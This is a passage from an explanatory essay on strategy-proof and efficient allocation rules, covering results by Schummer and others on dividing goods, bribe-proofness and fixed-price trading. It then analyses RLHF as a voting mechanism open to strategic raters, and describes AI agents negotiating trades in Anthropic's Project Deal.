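5. When *a* is less than *b*, the path of efficient divisions gives Ann all of B before any of A. The two paths meet only at their ends, where one person has everything. So *x* gives everything to one person, and by step 3 that person also gets everything when *a* equals *b*.

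For more than two goods, Schummer first considers people who agree on the relative values of all the goods except one. The goods they agree on then act like a single combined good, so one person must be a dictator by the argument above. He then shows that the same person must get everything under all other linear preferences.

The proof for two goods works even if only four valuations are possible, because each of the middle two has another valuation on either side, which is all that steps 3 and 4 require. Restricting people to whole numbers of points therefore doesn't avoid the impossibility. With only three valuations, the impossibility no longer holds. Suppose each person values A at twice as much as B, the same as B, or half as much. Ann gets A and Bob gets B, unless Bob values A relatively more than Ann does, in which case they swap. This rule is efficient and strategy-proof, and neither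 person is a dictator.

A mediator can't create this situation by asking cruder questions. If it asked only which good each person prefers, and swapped A and B when both wanted to, the rule would be strategy-proof but not efficient. Suppose Ann has A and values A at 60 and B at 40, while Bob has B and values A at 80 and B at 20. Both prefer A, so they don't swap, but both would be better off if Bob gave Ann all of B for half of A.

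### Shared goods and lotteries

Separating parents may also have to decide how much money to spend on something they share, such as their children's education. Schummer (1999), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency for Small Domains of Preferences over Public Goods*, showed that including a shared good doesn't remove the impossibility either. In his simplest case, two people with linear preferences, Ann and Bob, divide a sum among Ann's own use, Bob's own use and one public good that benefits both. An efficient and strategy-proof rule must again follow one person's wishes, spending the whole sum on either that person's own use or the public good, whichever that person values more.

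The possible divisions form a triangle, whose corners represent spending everything on Ann, on Bob or on the public good. Lotteries over three options also form a triangle, with one option at each corner. Schummer used this similarity to derive an impossibility for groups of any size that choose lotteries over three or more options. Aanund Hylland had proved that result in 1980, but Schummer showed that it follows from an impossibility on a much smaller domain.

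Hylland's result is stricter than Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance, which allowed a group to choose a dictator at random. Suppose two friends each have a favourite trip that is worth 100 to them and 0 to the other, and both value a third trip at 90. Choosing a dictator by coin toss gives each of them 50 on average, so both would prefer the third trip for certain. If efficiency means that no other lottery would be better for both before the draw, this rules out the random dictator and leaves only a fixed one.

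### Indivisible objects and bribes

Many goods can't be split, but people can often compensate each other with money. Schummer also studied this case. Suppose a couple owns two flats and some savings, and each of them must get exactly one flat. Every strategy-proof rule then has one of three forms:

- It always chooses the same settlement.
- It lets one person choose between two settlements fixed in advance.
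- It applies a default settlement unless both prefer one particular alternative.

None of these rules is fully efficient. The sums of money are fixed in advance, so both people could sometimes gain by swapping flats for a different payment. If neither person may end up owing money, efficiency becomes a weaker requirement, because some of those swaps are no longer allowed. Even then, the only efficient and strategy-proof rules let one person choose a flat and keep all the savings.

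People who can pay each other may also arrange a lie together. Suppose the default gives Ann the flat by the park, and she and Bob will swap only if both agree. Bob would gain $100,000 from swapping and Ann would lose $10,000. If Bob pays Ann $50,000 to say that she wants to swap, he gains $50,000 overall and she gains $40,000.

Schummer calls a rule bribe-proof if nobody can gain by lying and no two people can both gain by one paying the other to lie. He found that when there are as many objects as people, the only bribe-proof rules ignore everyone's reports and always choose the same settlement. Even a dictatorship isn't bribe-proof, because Bob can pay the dictator to choose the other flat. If there are more objects than people, a bribe-proof rule can let each person choose from their own separate set of objects, but it cannot let anyone's choice affect the others.

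*Manipulation through Bribes* (Schummer, 2000) extends the result to a wide range of decisions in which people can pay each other. If their valuations can vary freely enough, only constant rules are bribe-proof. The median on a continuous line is an exception when each person's loss equals the distance between the outcome and their favourite point. Anyone who can shift the median loses as much as the distance it moves, and nobody else gains more than that, so no bribe is worth paying. If the group can choose only whole numbers, bribes can work, because a median voter whose favourite point is 1.5 doesn't care whether the result is 1 or 2 and will change it for a small payment.

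The theorem assumes that the briber and the person bribed trust each other, which Schummer describes as a worst case. Bribery seems a minor concern when two people divide their own property, because Ann and Bob both prefer the deal with the bribe and no one else loses by it. In a larger group, two members could use a bribe to profit at the expense of a third.

### How often lying pays, and how much

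*On the Manipulability of Efficient Exchange Rules* (Tierney, 2016) examines how common opportunities for manipulation are when people trade one good for money under efficient and individually rational rules, since people might accept a rule that they can manipulate only rarely. It covers a large class of cases in which a competitive market would leave everyone with some money. Every case in this class has another arbitrarily close to it in which somebody could gain by lying. Two kinds of lie are enough to show this, namely exaggerating one's attachment to what one already owns and misstating one's preferences by a tiny amount.

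Tierney nevertheless considers strategy-proofness too strong a requirement, because lying takes information and effort, so people won't do it at every opportunity. *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation* (Schummer, 1999) had earlier applied the same idea. It assumes that people don't bother to lie for a small gain, and looks for efficient rules under which no one can gain much by lying. The paper measures the gain in goods so that it doesn't depend on how utility is scaled. If the limit is 10% of good A, for instance, lying must never leave anyone better off than being honest and receiving an extra 10% of A.

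A rule that meets this limit works as follows, with Ann as the favoured person.

1. If Bob values A, relative to B, at least as much as Ann does, he gets 20% of A and she gets everything else.
2. Otherwise, Bob gets the amount of B that Ann values as much as 10% of A.
3. If even the whole of B is worth less to Ann than that, Bob gets all of B and enough of A to make up the difference.

Suppose Ann values A at 80 points and B at 20, while Bob values A at 20 and B at 80. To Ann, 10% of A is worth 8 points, the same as 40% of B. Bob gets 40% of B, which is worth 32 points to him, and Ann keeps the rest, which is worth 92 points to her. A fully strategy-proof and efficient rule would give one of them 100 points and the other nothing.

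Schummer calculated that if all valuations are equally likely, Bob gets about 18 points on average. If the rule may also allow gains worth up to 10% of B, a different version gives him about 34. The first rule gives Bob all of B in some cases however small the limit is, although a smaller limit requires Ann to care less about B. Under exact strategy-proofness he would always get nothing, so even a slight relaxation has a disproportionate effect on what the rule can do.

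But the rule is still very unequal. Schummer proved that if gains from lying may be worth no more than 10% of A, every efficient rule always gives the same person at least 80% of A. Under any such rule, the less favoured person does no better than Bob does under this one. Adjusted Winner guarantees an honest person at least 50 points, but in the example with the house, Ann gained 32 points by lying. A mediator that always divides the goods efficiently therefore can't both treat the two people roughly equally and keep the gains from lying small.

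### Trading at a price fixed in advance

Giving up efficiency allows fairer rules. *Strategy-Proof Exchange* (Barberà and Jackson, 1995) shows that when people trade goods they already own, the strategy-proof rules amount to trading in a limited number of proportions fixed in advance. Schummer explains that this result assumes a rule treats everyone alike and is non-bossy, meaning that nobody can change what others get without changing what they get themselves.

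An assistant could apply this to a divorce by giving each person half of every good and setting an exchange rate, such as one unit of A for one unit of B. Each person says which way they want to trade and how much. If one wants to give up A for B and the other wants to give up B for A, the assistant carries out the smaller of the two trades. Neither can change the rate or force the other to trade more, so neither gains by lying. Each can refuse to trade and keep half of everything.

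Suppose Ann values A at 60 points and B at 40, while Bob values A at 40 and B at 60. Ann trades her half of B for Bob's half of A, and each ends up with 60 points, as they would under Adjusted Winner if both reported honestly.

Suppose that Ann values the goods at 80 and 20 and Bob at 60 and 40. At one for one, both want to trade B for A, so no trade happens and each stays at 50 points. If Ann gave her half of B for a quarter of A, she would have 60 points and Bob would have 55. A rate of two units of B for one of A would allow this trade, but the first couple would not trade at that rate. The assistant also can't choose the rate after hearing what people want, because they would then have a reason to misstate their values.

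Barberà and Jackson found that such rules remain inefficient even as the number of traders grows. But *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that when a buyer and a seller bargain over a single price, fixing that price in advance can preserve at least half of the possible gains under certain conditions.

Efficiency and strategy-proofness are compatible in some special cases. If people can use goods only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, fixed-price trading can be efficient. *Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2014) credits this result to Antonio Nicolò. Ju gives another example, in which two people share an income that is the same whatever happens. If they agree on the probabilities of future events and neither likes risk, splitting the income equally in every event is efficient,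 and nobody can manipulate the split because it doesn't depend on what they report.

### More than two people

With three heirs, an efficient and strategy-proof rule no longer has to be dictatorial. In an example Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein found in 1981, the third heir's preferences determine which of the other two gets the whole estate, and the third heir always gets nothing. No heir can gain by lying, because the third heir's report can't affect her own share and the other two can't influence the choice.

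Zhou conjectured that with three or more people, every efficient and strategy-proof rule has someone who never gets anything. Mikiko Kato and Shinji Ohseto disproved this in 2002 with a rule for four or more people in which anyone could get everything. Their rule still gives the whole estate to a single person in each case, as do all the other known rules of this kind.

*Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods* (Momi 2017) proves that if there are at least as many goods as people, every efficient and strategy-proof rule gives all the goods to one person, though who that is can vary with people's preferences. The theorem assumes that people prefer mixtures of goods to extremes, so it does not directly apply to the linear preferences behind Adjusted Winner's points. Momi had already shown that for three people, such a rule must either be dictatorial or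 work like Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's. It is not known whether such a rule can ever divide the goods among several people if there are four or more of them and fewer goods than people.

Goswami and colleagues prove that if the rule is also non-bossy and small changes in preferences never cause jumps in the outcome, a single person must always get everything, however many people there are. Their domain includes certain preferences in which one good serves as money.

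Shigehiro Serizawa and John Weymark proved in 2003 that no efficient and strategy-proof rule for dividing goods can guarantee each person a minimum amount, however small. Their result holds for any number of people and goods, provided the domain of preferences is broad enough.

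## A language model trained on many people's ratings

Everyone who uses a language model gets the same model, unlike two heirs, who can each receive something different. Developers shape its behaviour partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps.

1. Raters read a prompt and two possible answers, and say which answer they prefer.
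2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *z* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))). The developer looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely.
3. The developer trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The result is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over answers.

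RLHF turns many people's labels into one policy, so it is a mechanism. The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a single shared score. If raters want different things, fitting the model combines their conflicting preferences and so acts as a voting rule.

### Which voting rule RLHF resembles

If the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score, the rule is the Borda count, which ranks answers by the probability that a random rater prefers each one to a randomly drawn alternative. At the best fit, the share of comparisons that the model predicts an answer will win must equal the share it did win. The predicted share rises with the answer's score, so answers that win more comparisons get higher scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics back to 1929, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later restated it for RLHF.

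The earlier manipulation of the Borda count therefore works here too. The three friends are now the raters, the trips A, B, C and D are the answers, and an answer gets a point for each comparison it wins. If the third rater falsely says that C and D are also better than A, a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer switches from A to B, which she prefers.

Real pipelines often differ from this ideal. Many developers first take a majority vote on each comparison, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. The third rater's lie would then fail, because A still beats every other answer by two votes to one. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that usually only one person labels each comparison. They show that the fitted scores then rank first any Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer in a majority of the comparisons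 between the two.

These versions can also be manipulated. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that no strategy-proof rule, even one that uses chance, always chooses the Condorcet winner when one exists.

RLHF can also lose welfare when every rater is honest, because a comparison doesn't record how much someone cares. Halpern and colleagues report bounds on this loss for utilities between 0 and 1 and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how reliably raters choose the answer they like better. If RLHF has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best answer is, in the worst case, worth between about η times and a constant multiple of η² times as much as the one RLHF picks. If each rater labels only one comparison, no method can guarantee a factor better than about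 η/2. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this factor, but it isn't strategy-proof because it chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

### How one rater can distort the result

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport on purpose. The model has *k* raters, and each rater's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's *d* features. Each rater labels *n* comparisons that the developer has chosen. An honest rater's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with her true weights, while a manipulator labels as if her weights were different. The developer wants to maximise the raters' average utility.

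The paper tests two methods designed for raters who disagree, and raters can manipulate both. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises a cautious estimate of total utility. Suppose the first rater cares only about humour and the second only about detail, both with weight 1. Answer *a* scores ½ on both features, while answer *b* scores ¾ on humour and 0 on detail. If both raters are honest, *a* wins with a total utility of 1 against ¾, and the first rater gets ½. She can instead label as if she disliked detail as much as she likes humour. Her apparent utility from *a* then falls to 0, which lowers its total to ½, so *b* wins and her true utility rises to ¾. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is meant to help whichever rater is worst off.

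The damage can be much greater if the manipulator exaggerates a feature that nobody cares about. The following numbers fit the paper's construction, with eleven raters and a maximum weight of 10.

| | Accuracy | Humour | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer *a* | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer *b* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

Ten raters care only about accuracy and an eleventh cares only about humour, all with weight 1. If everyone labels honestly, *a* wins with a total utility of 9.9 against 0.1 for *b*. But if the eleventh labels as if she cared only about rhyme, with weight 10, *b* appears to have a total of 9.95 and wins. She gains 0.1, while the true total utility falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

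The eleventh rater can claim a weight of 10 by always choosing the answer that rhymes better, because under the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent choices imply stronger preferences. An honest rater with a weight of 1 on accuracy would choose *a* over an answer with no accuracy only about 73% of the time.

The example depends on the other raters having weak preferences. In the paper's version, each has only 1/(*k* − 1) of the maximum weight. If all ten had weight 10, *a* would be worth 99 and the lie would fail. A developer could also block this lie by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, though that would not make the method strategy-proof. So the paper's conclusion that one rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad applies when most raters have mild preferences and one pretends to have strong ones.

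### The limit of 1/*k*

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategy-proof version of RLHF achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare. The proof turns RLHF into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

1. Take any election with *k* voters and at least four candidates. Turn each candidate into an answer with a feature of its own, so that a rater can value the answers in any order.
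2. Give each rater a weight of 1 for her favourite and slightly less than 1 for her second choice. Her other weights are close to 0 but keep the order of her ranking.
3. Elect whichever candidate the RLHF method picks. If the method is strategy-proof, so is this voting rule.
4. By the theorem, the rule either has a dictator or never elects more than two of the candidates.
5. If there is a dictator, suppose that everyone else ranks her favourite last and her second choice first. The method picks her favourite, with a total utility of 1, although her second choice would give almost *k*.
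6. If only two candidates can win, suppose that everyone puts two others at the top. The method then achieves almost nothing.

In a less extreme case, the loss comes from passing over a compromise. Five raters each have a favourite answer worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise answer is worth 0.9 to all five. A dictator gets her favourite, so average welfare is 0.2 instead of 0.9. The approximation ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. As the value of the compromise approaches 1, the ratio approaches 1/5.

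More data doesn't help, because the bound doesn't depend on errors in estimating what people want. As long as raters might give false labels, the bound applies even if a developer could perfectly infer the weights implied by each rater's labels.

### Choosing a rater by lot

A developer might hope to do better with a lottery. Gibbard gave three examples of strategy-proof lotteries in his 1977 paper:

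- Draw one ballot from a hat and choose its first option.
- Draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them.
- Toss a coin to decide which of these two methods to use.

By Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance, every strategy-proof rule with ranked ballots is a random mixture of rules that consult a single voter and rules that can select only two of the options. Of these, only random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice, is also efficient.

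Random dictatorship is fair if everyone has an equal chance of being drawn, but it does nothing to find a compromise. In the example with five raters, each gets an expected utility of 0.2, although all five would prefer the compromise.

The theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options, but raters often are. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to voters with ties is both strategy-proof and guaranteed to produce an efficient lottery. This holds even for a much weaker form of strategy-proofness.

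### Does the limit hold for randomised policies?

In an appendix, Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the 1/*k* limit to randomised policies by citing a later theorem from Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978). They describe strategy-proof rules as mixtures of dictatorships and rules restricted to two options, but the theorem also allows rules that depend on only one voter's preferences and don't always choose her favourite option.

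For example, a rule could pick a rater at random and then toss a coin between her top two answers. No rater gains by lying about her preferences under this rule. In the example with five raters, it chooses the compromise half the time, so average welfare is 0.55 rather than 0.2. The case used in the appendix, where everyone's second choice is the same, does not rule out this rule.

The limit returns in a different case for rules that use only rankings. Suppose each rater has a long list of answers that she values almost as much as her favourite. One compromise appears on every list and can be anywhere on each one, but nobody else wants the other answers on a rater's list. A rule that uses one rater's ranking at a time has no information about which of her answers the others would also like, so it will rarely choose the compromise if the lists are long enough. A rule restricted to two options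 will also usually miss the compromise. With enough answers, the approximation ratio therefore gets arbitrarily close to 1/*k*.

The limit is less certain for lotteries that take account of how strongly people feel. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, explain that Gibbard's 1978 theorem covers procedures in which each person has finitely many strategies, but not rules that let people report any numerical utilities they like. In the RLHF model, a manipulator can imitate any weights within the limit, so the theorem does not directly apply. A real rater has only finitely many ways to label *n* comparisons, which might allow another proof, but the appendix doesn't attempt one. Nobody has fully described the strategy-proof lotteries that use numerical utilities, and Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden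 Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, still call this an open problem.

### How much welfare a strategy-proof rule can guarantee

*A Note on Relaxation and Rounding in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2016) credits Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz with starting the study of approximation as a way to get strategy-proof rules without payments. Researchers ask what share of the best welfare a strategy-proof rule can guarantee, rather than whether it can be optimal.

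Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen apply this to range voting, in which people give each option a score from 0 to 1 and the option with the highest total wins. Range voting maximises welfare if everyone is honest, but it isn't strategy-proof. Their results assume that each voter's utilities run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, with no ties. In the table, *m* is the number of options.

| Strategy-proof rule | Setting | Guaranteed share of the best welfare |
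|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 options | All |
| Best rule without chance | *k* voters, at least 4 options | At most 1/*k* |
| Option drawn at random | Many voters | About 1/*m* |
| Best lottery using only rankings | Many voters, large *m* | At least 0.37/*m*^(3/4), at most a multiple of 1/*m*^(2/3) |
| Best lottery using only rankings | Many voters, 3 options | Between 0.616 and 0.641 |
| Best lottery using numerical scores | General limit | Less than 0.94 |

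The guarantee of 0.37/*m*^(3/4) comes from a simple lottery. Three times out of four, it picks an option at random. Otherwise it picks a random voter and then a random option from the top √*m* in her ranking. With 10,000 options, this guarantees 0.037% of the best welfare, compared with 0.01% for a purely random choice. Using numerical scores can raise the guarantee. With three options, one lottery that uses a single voter's scores guarantees more than 0.66 of the best welfare, which no lottery based on rankings can match.

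For lotteries, the limit of 1/*k* applies only if there are many answers as well as many raters. With 1,000 raters and only four possible answers, picking an answer at random guarantees a quarter of the best welfare, far more than 1/1,000. The appendix proof uses more answers than raters, which is reasonable for a chatbot that can answer a prompt in countless ways.

A developer could instead prepare three versions of a model and let raters choose among them. The guarantee could then exceed 0.6 however many raters there are. But it would be relative to the best of the three versions, so the developer would already have made many of the important choices.

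Checking some reports would help much more. Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015), in *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*, show that choosing an option by lottery can guarantee almost all of the maximum welfare if a few people's reports can be verified. The number of people to check grows with the logarithm of the number of options and does not depend on how many people vote. But developers can rarely verify which of two answers somebody really prefers.

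### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategy-proof under stronger assumptions. It uses maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs), which here are the weights that best explain each rater's labels.

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately.
2. Around each estimate, form a set of weights that the labels do not rule out.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Because each rater's weights are uncertain, this gives a set of possible medians.
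4. Choose the policy that does best if the true medians are the least favourable ones in this set.

The method relies on the assumption that each feature has a range and that, for any combination of values within these ranges, some policy achieves that combination on average. The achievable combinations then form a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature.

The best policy can then set each feature separately. If the median weight on humour is positive, the policy makes answers as humorous as possible, and if it is negative, as serious as possible. This amounts to a majority vote between two options on each feature. If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying.

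#### Errors from limited data

Labels are noisy, so the estimates can be wrong, and an error may give someone a reason to lie. A rater can gain at most κ√(*d*/*n*) by lying, ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor κ is smaller if her comparisons cover all the features well. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons.

If all raters are honest, the policy's average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most about √(*d*/*k*) + κ\**k*√(*d*/*n*). The first term comes from using medians instead of averages. The second comes from estimation errors, and κ\* measures how well the data cover the features of the best policy. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second unless everyone labels more comparisons. If κ\* is 1, the two terms are equal when each rater labels *k*³ comparisons, which is 1,000 each for 10 raters and a million each for 100.

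One of the constants in these formulas grows exponentially with the largest reward an answer can have. If rewards range from −5 to 5, it is about 150. With 15 features and 1,000 comparisons per rater, √(*d*/*n*) is 0.12, and multiplying by 150 gives 18, which is more than the whole range of rewards. The formulas are only upper limits, so actual gains and losses could be much smaller, but for realistic amounts of data the formulas guarantee very little.

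#### Medians and strong minorities

For the first error term, the proof also assumes that the median weight approaches the average as the number of raters grows, provided extreme weights are rare. This is true if weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general.

Suppose a model can add anything from very few warnings (−1) to very many (+1). Sixty raters slightly prefer fewer (weight −0.1), and forty strongly prefer more (weight 1). The average weight is 0.34, so adding as many warnings as possible gives the highest average welfare, 0.34. The median weight is −0.1, so the method adds as few as possible, and average welfare is −0.34. Adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't change this.

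#### How realistic the box is

Features of text often constrain each other. An answer can't be both as short as possible and as detailed as possible, and simple language limits technical precision. When only some combinations of features are possible, raters may be able to gain by misreporting, as Claudia could when the planner had only two hotels to offer.

The method also needs a known list of features, utilities that are weighted sums of them, and a separate record of each rater's labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave other kinds of utility and restricted sets of policies for future work. The method seems best suited to a small panel deciding a few independent settings, such as formality or emoji use, where a majority vote on each setting would achieve much the same result.

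### Pooled feedback as a random rater

Standard RLHF pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is strategy-proof in a setting where utilities are weighted sums of known features and the deployed model repeatedly chooses between two answers, in comparisons similar to those used in training. The model must also choose at random, with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply.

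Under these conditions, pooled RLHF gives every person the same expected utility as a procedure that picks a random rater for each question and follows her choice. If an honest rater always chooses the answer she prefers, she has no reason to lie, because her label matters only when the procedure picks her. But if honest labels are noisy, she can gain by choosing her preferred answer more consistently.

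This result seems to conflict with the example in which RLHF behaves like a Borda count, but the two differ in how the language model uses the scores. With the same three raters and four answers, if the model chooses between random pairs of answers, the fit makes each answer appear in proportion to the number of comparisons it won.

| Labels | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 44% | 39% | 17% | 0% |
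| Third rater ranks B, C, D, A | 33% | 39% | 22% | 6% |

The third rater's true ranking is B, A, C, D. Her lie only replaces A with C and D, which she likes less, and does not make B more common. But if the model always gave the top-scoring answer, the same lie would get her B instead of A.

Developers control where a model falls between these two cases by choosing how strongly to optimise it. Halpern and colleagues give a formula in which training multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score. When β is large, even a small difference in scores can shift a lot of probability to the top answer. They also describe research on preference collapse, in which strong optimisation concentrates a model on a few answers and amplifies majority views. Stronger optimisation therefore probably gives raters more reason to misreport, although neither paper tests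 this.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that their model allows strategy-proof rules other than random dictatorship, such as a majority vote on every question. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule these out because it requires that people be able to rank the outcomes in any way. In their model, each question has only two answers, and a person's total utility is the sum of her utilities from separate questions. A prompt with many possible answers does not have this structure.

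### Worst cases and typical losses

With *k* raters, random dictatorship gives each rater her favourite with probability 1/*k*, so it guarantees at least 1/*k* of the maximum welfare if utilities cannot be negative. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure utility relative to a coin toss between the two answers, so it can be negative and the guarantee does not hold.

Suppose nine people each prefer answer X to answer Y by 1 unit, and a tenth prefers Y by 10 units. Choosing Y gives a total 0.5 units higher than a coin toss gives on average. A random dictator chooses X nine times out of ten, which gives an average total 0.4 units lower than a coin toss, because the tenth person's loss outweighs the others' combined gain.

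To see how common such cases are, the researchers used people's choices in four areas: who should receive a kidney, where to send donated food, what a self-driving car should do in a trolley problem, and which of two answers from a language model is better. They estimated the weight each person gave to between 5 and 20 features and calculated the welfare that different rules would produce. In all four areas, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best welfare. For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on which features were good but differed in how much they cared about them. In the trolley problems and the language model data, they disagreed more often about whether a feature was good or bad.

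The language model data came from 2,387 annotators. Random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the rule that maximised total welfare each left some of them worse off than a coin toss would have. When people's choices were highly consistent, random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly.

These results suggest that the worst cases are a poor guide to typical losses, at least for choices between two answers. They are weaker evidence about open-ended prompts, where a good compromise may be nobody's favourite. The analysis also used only 15 features to summarise each answer in the language model data, which may hide the unusual answers that only one person wants. Those answers make the worst cases so bad.

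### Would raters lie?

The four datasets record real choices, but the analysis treats them as honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters might misreport and work out the consequences, but they don't observe raters who do. They suggest that raters could mislabel answers to promote a particular political narrative or bias. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

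Raters' motive to misreport their preferences probably varies widely. A paid rater may never use the model, and her labels are a small part of the data. But if each comparison has only one label, she alone decides how that comparison counts, and a few raters may supply most of the labels on a specialised topic. Users who rate answers in a product they rely on have more reason to care about the result.

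An organised group of raters could have more influence than any individual. Strategy-proofness does not protect against coordinated lying, because it only ensures that nobody can gain by lying alone. Some RLHF methods are designed to tolerate a fraction of corrupted labels, whatever the motive. These may defend better against a coordinated campaign, but they don't remove an individual rater's reason to exaggerate.

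## AI agents that buy and sell for people

When people use AI agents to buy and sell, each person has their own agent, which negotiates with other people's agents, whereas raters all shape one language model that everybody uses. The agents and the market's rules still form a mechanism, because what people tell their agents affects who trades with whom and at what price.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long experiment in December 2025 in which 69 of the company's employees let copies of its model, Claude, buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes. It asked what they would sell and for how much, what they wanted to buy and what they would pay, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed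 deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard that the buyer already owned, and the participants then met to hand over the goods.

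Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku for the same items. On average, it received $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences for a market with a median price of $12. In one case, the same owner sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. The averages may overstate the effect of haggling if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

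People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not notice. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily arise by chance. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06.

This matters for honesty as well as inequality. Someone who can't tell whether her agent got a good price will also struggle to tell whether lying to the agent would have helped. People may therefore learn very little from experience about when to misreport.

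### Tough instructions and high asking prices

The experiment offers a hint about misreporting, though it wasn't designed to study it. Some participants told Claude to negotiate hard and start with very low offers, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also stated asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant.

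Higher stated prices went with higher sale prices, while a tough manner made no clear difference. Sellers may have stated higher prices because their items were worth more, so the data can't establish that a seller should exaggerate what she wants. The owner of a good snowboard will ask for more than the owner of some ping-pong balls, and will get more, without exaggerating.

Each participant gave one interview for all four markets, so an owner's stated price for an item never varied. A real test would give the same agent the same item with a randomly chosen asking price, and record how often it sold and for how much. The closest case is a lab-grown ruby, which Opus listed for $60 and sold for $65 after several agents competed for it, while Haiku listed it for $40 and sold it for $35. But the two sales differed in model as well as asking price.

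Owners also told Claude the lowest price they would accept. Lying about this minimum is riskier than inflating the asking price, which both sides expect to fall. The agent uses the minimum to decide when to walk away, so a seller who overstates it can lose a sale she would have been glad to make.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A market designer might hope to find rules under which nobody has a reason to exaggerate. Even for two people and a single item, this is impossible without losing some worthwhile trades. Suppose the seller values the item at *s* and the buyer values it at *b*. Each knows only their own value. The two values are independent, each can lie anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale makes sense. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism has an equilibrium that meets all three of these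 conditions:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Neither person expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to add money.

*Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) gives the theorem in this form. Myerson's example of an object worth either $0 or $80 to its seller shows the same problem when the seller and buyer each have only two possible values.

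The theorem uses the equilibrium standard, which is weaker than strategy-proofness because honesty has to be best only on average, not whatever the other person does. Every strategy-proof mechanism also meets this standard, so the theorem covers those mechanisms and many others. The equilibrium version of the revelation principle extends it to two agents haggling in free text. A market operator can't avoid the impossibility by using the profit from some deals to subsidise others. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2025) points out that the impossibility remains even if the budget has to balance only in expectation.

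The reason is easiest to see when both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

1. Suppose the item changes hands whenever *b* is greater than *s*. A buyer with value *b* then gets it with probability *b*.
2. If her value were higher by a tiny amount ε, she could still report *b*, and she would expect to gain ε*b* more than before. Honesty has to give her at least as much. Adding up these increments from 0 to *b* shows that she must expect a gain of at least *b*²/2. The average of this over all buyers is 1/6.
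3. By the same reasoning, a seller with value *s* must expect at least (1 − *s*)²/2, which also averages 1/6.
4. The two people therefore need 1/3 between them. But trade creates only 1/6 on average, even if they never miss a worthwhile sale. Somebody else would have to pay the rest.

### Splitting the difference

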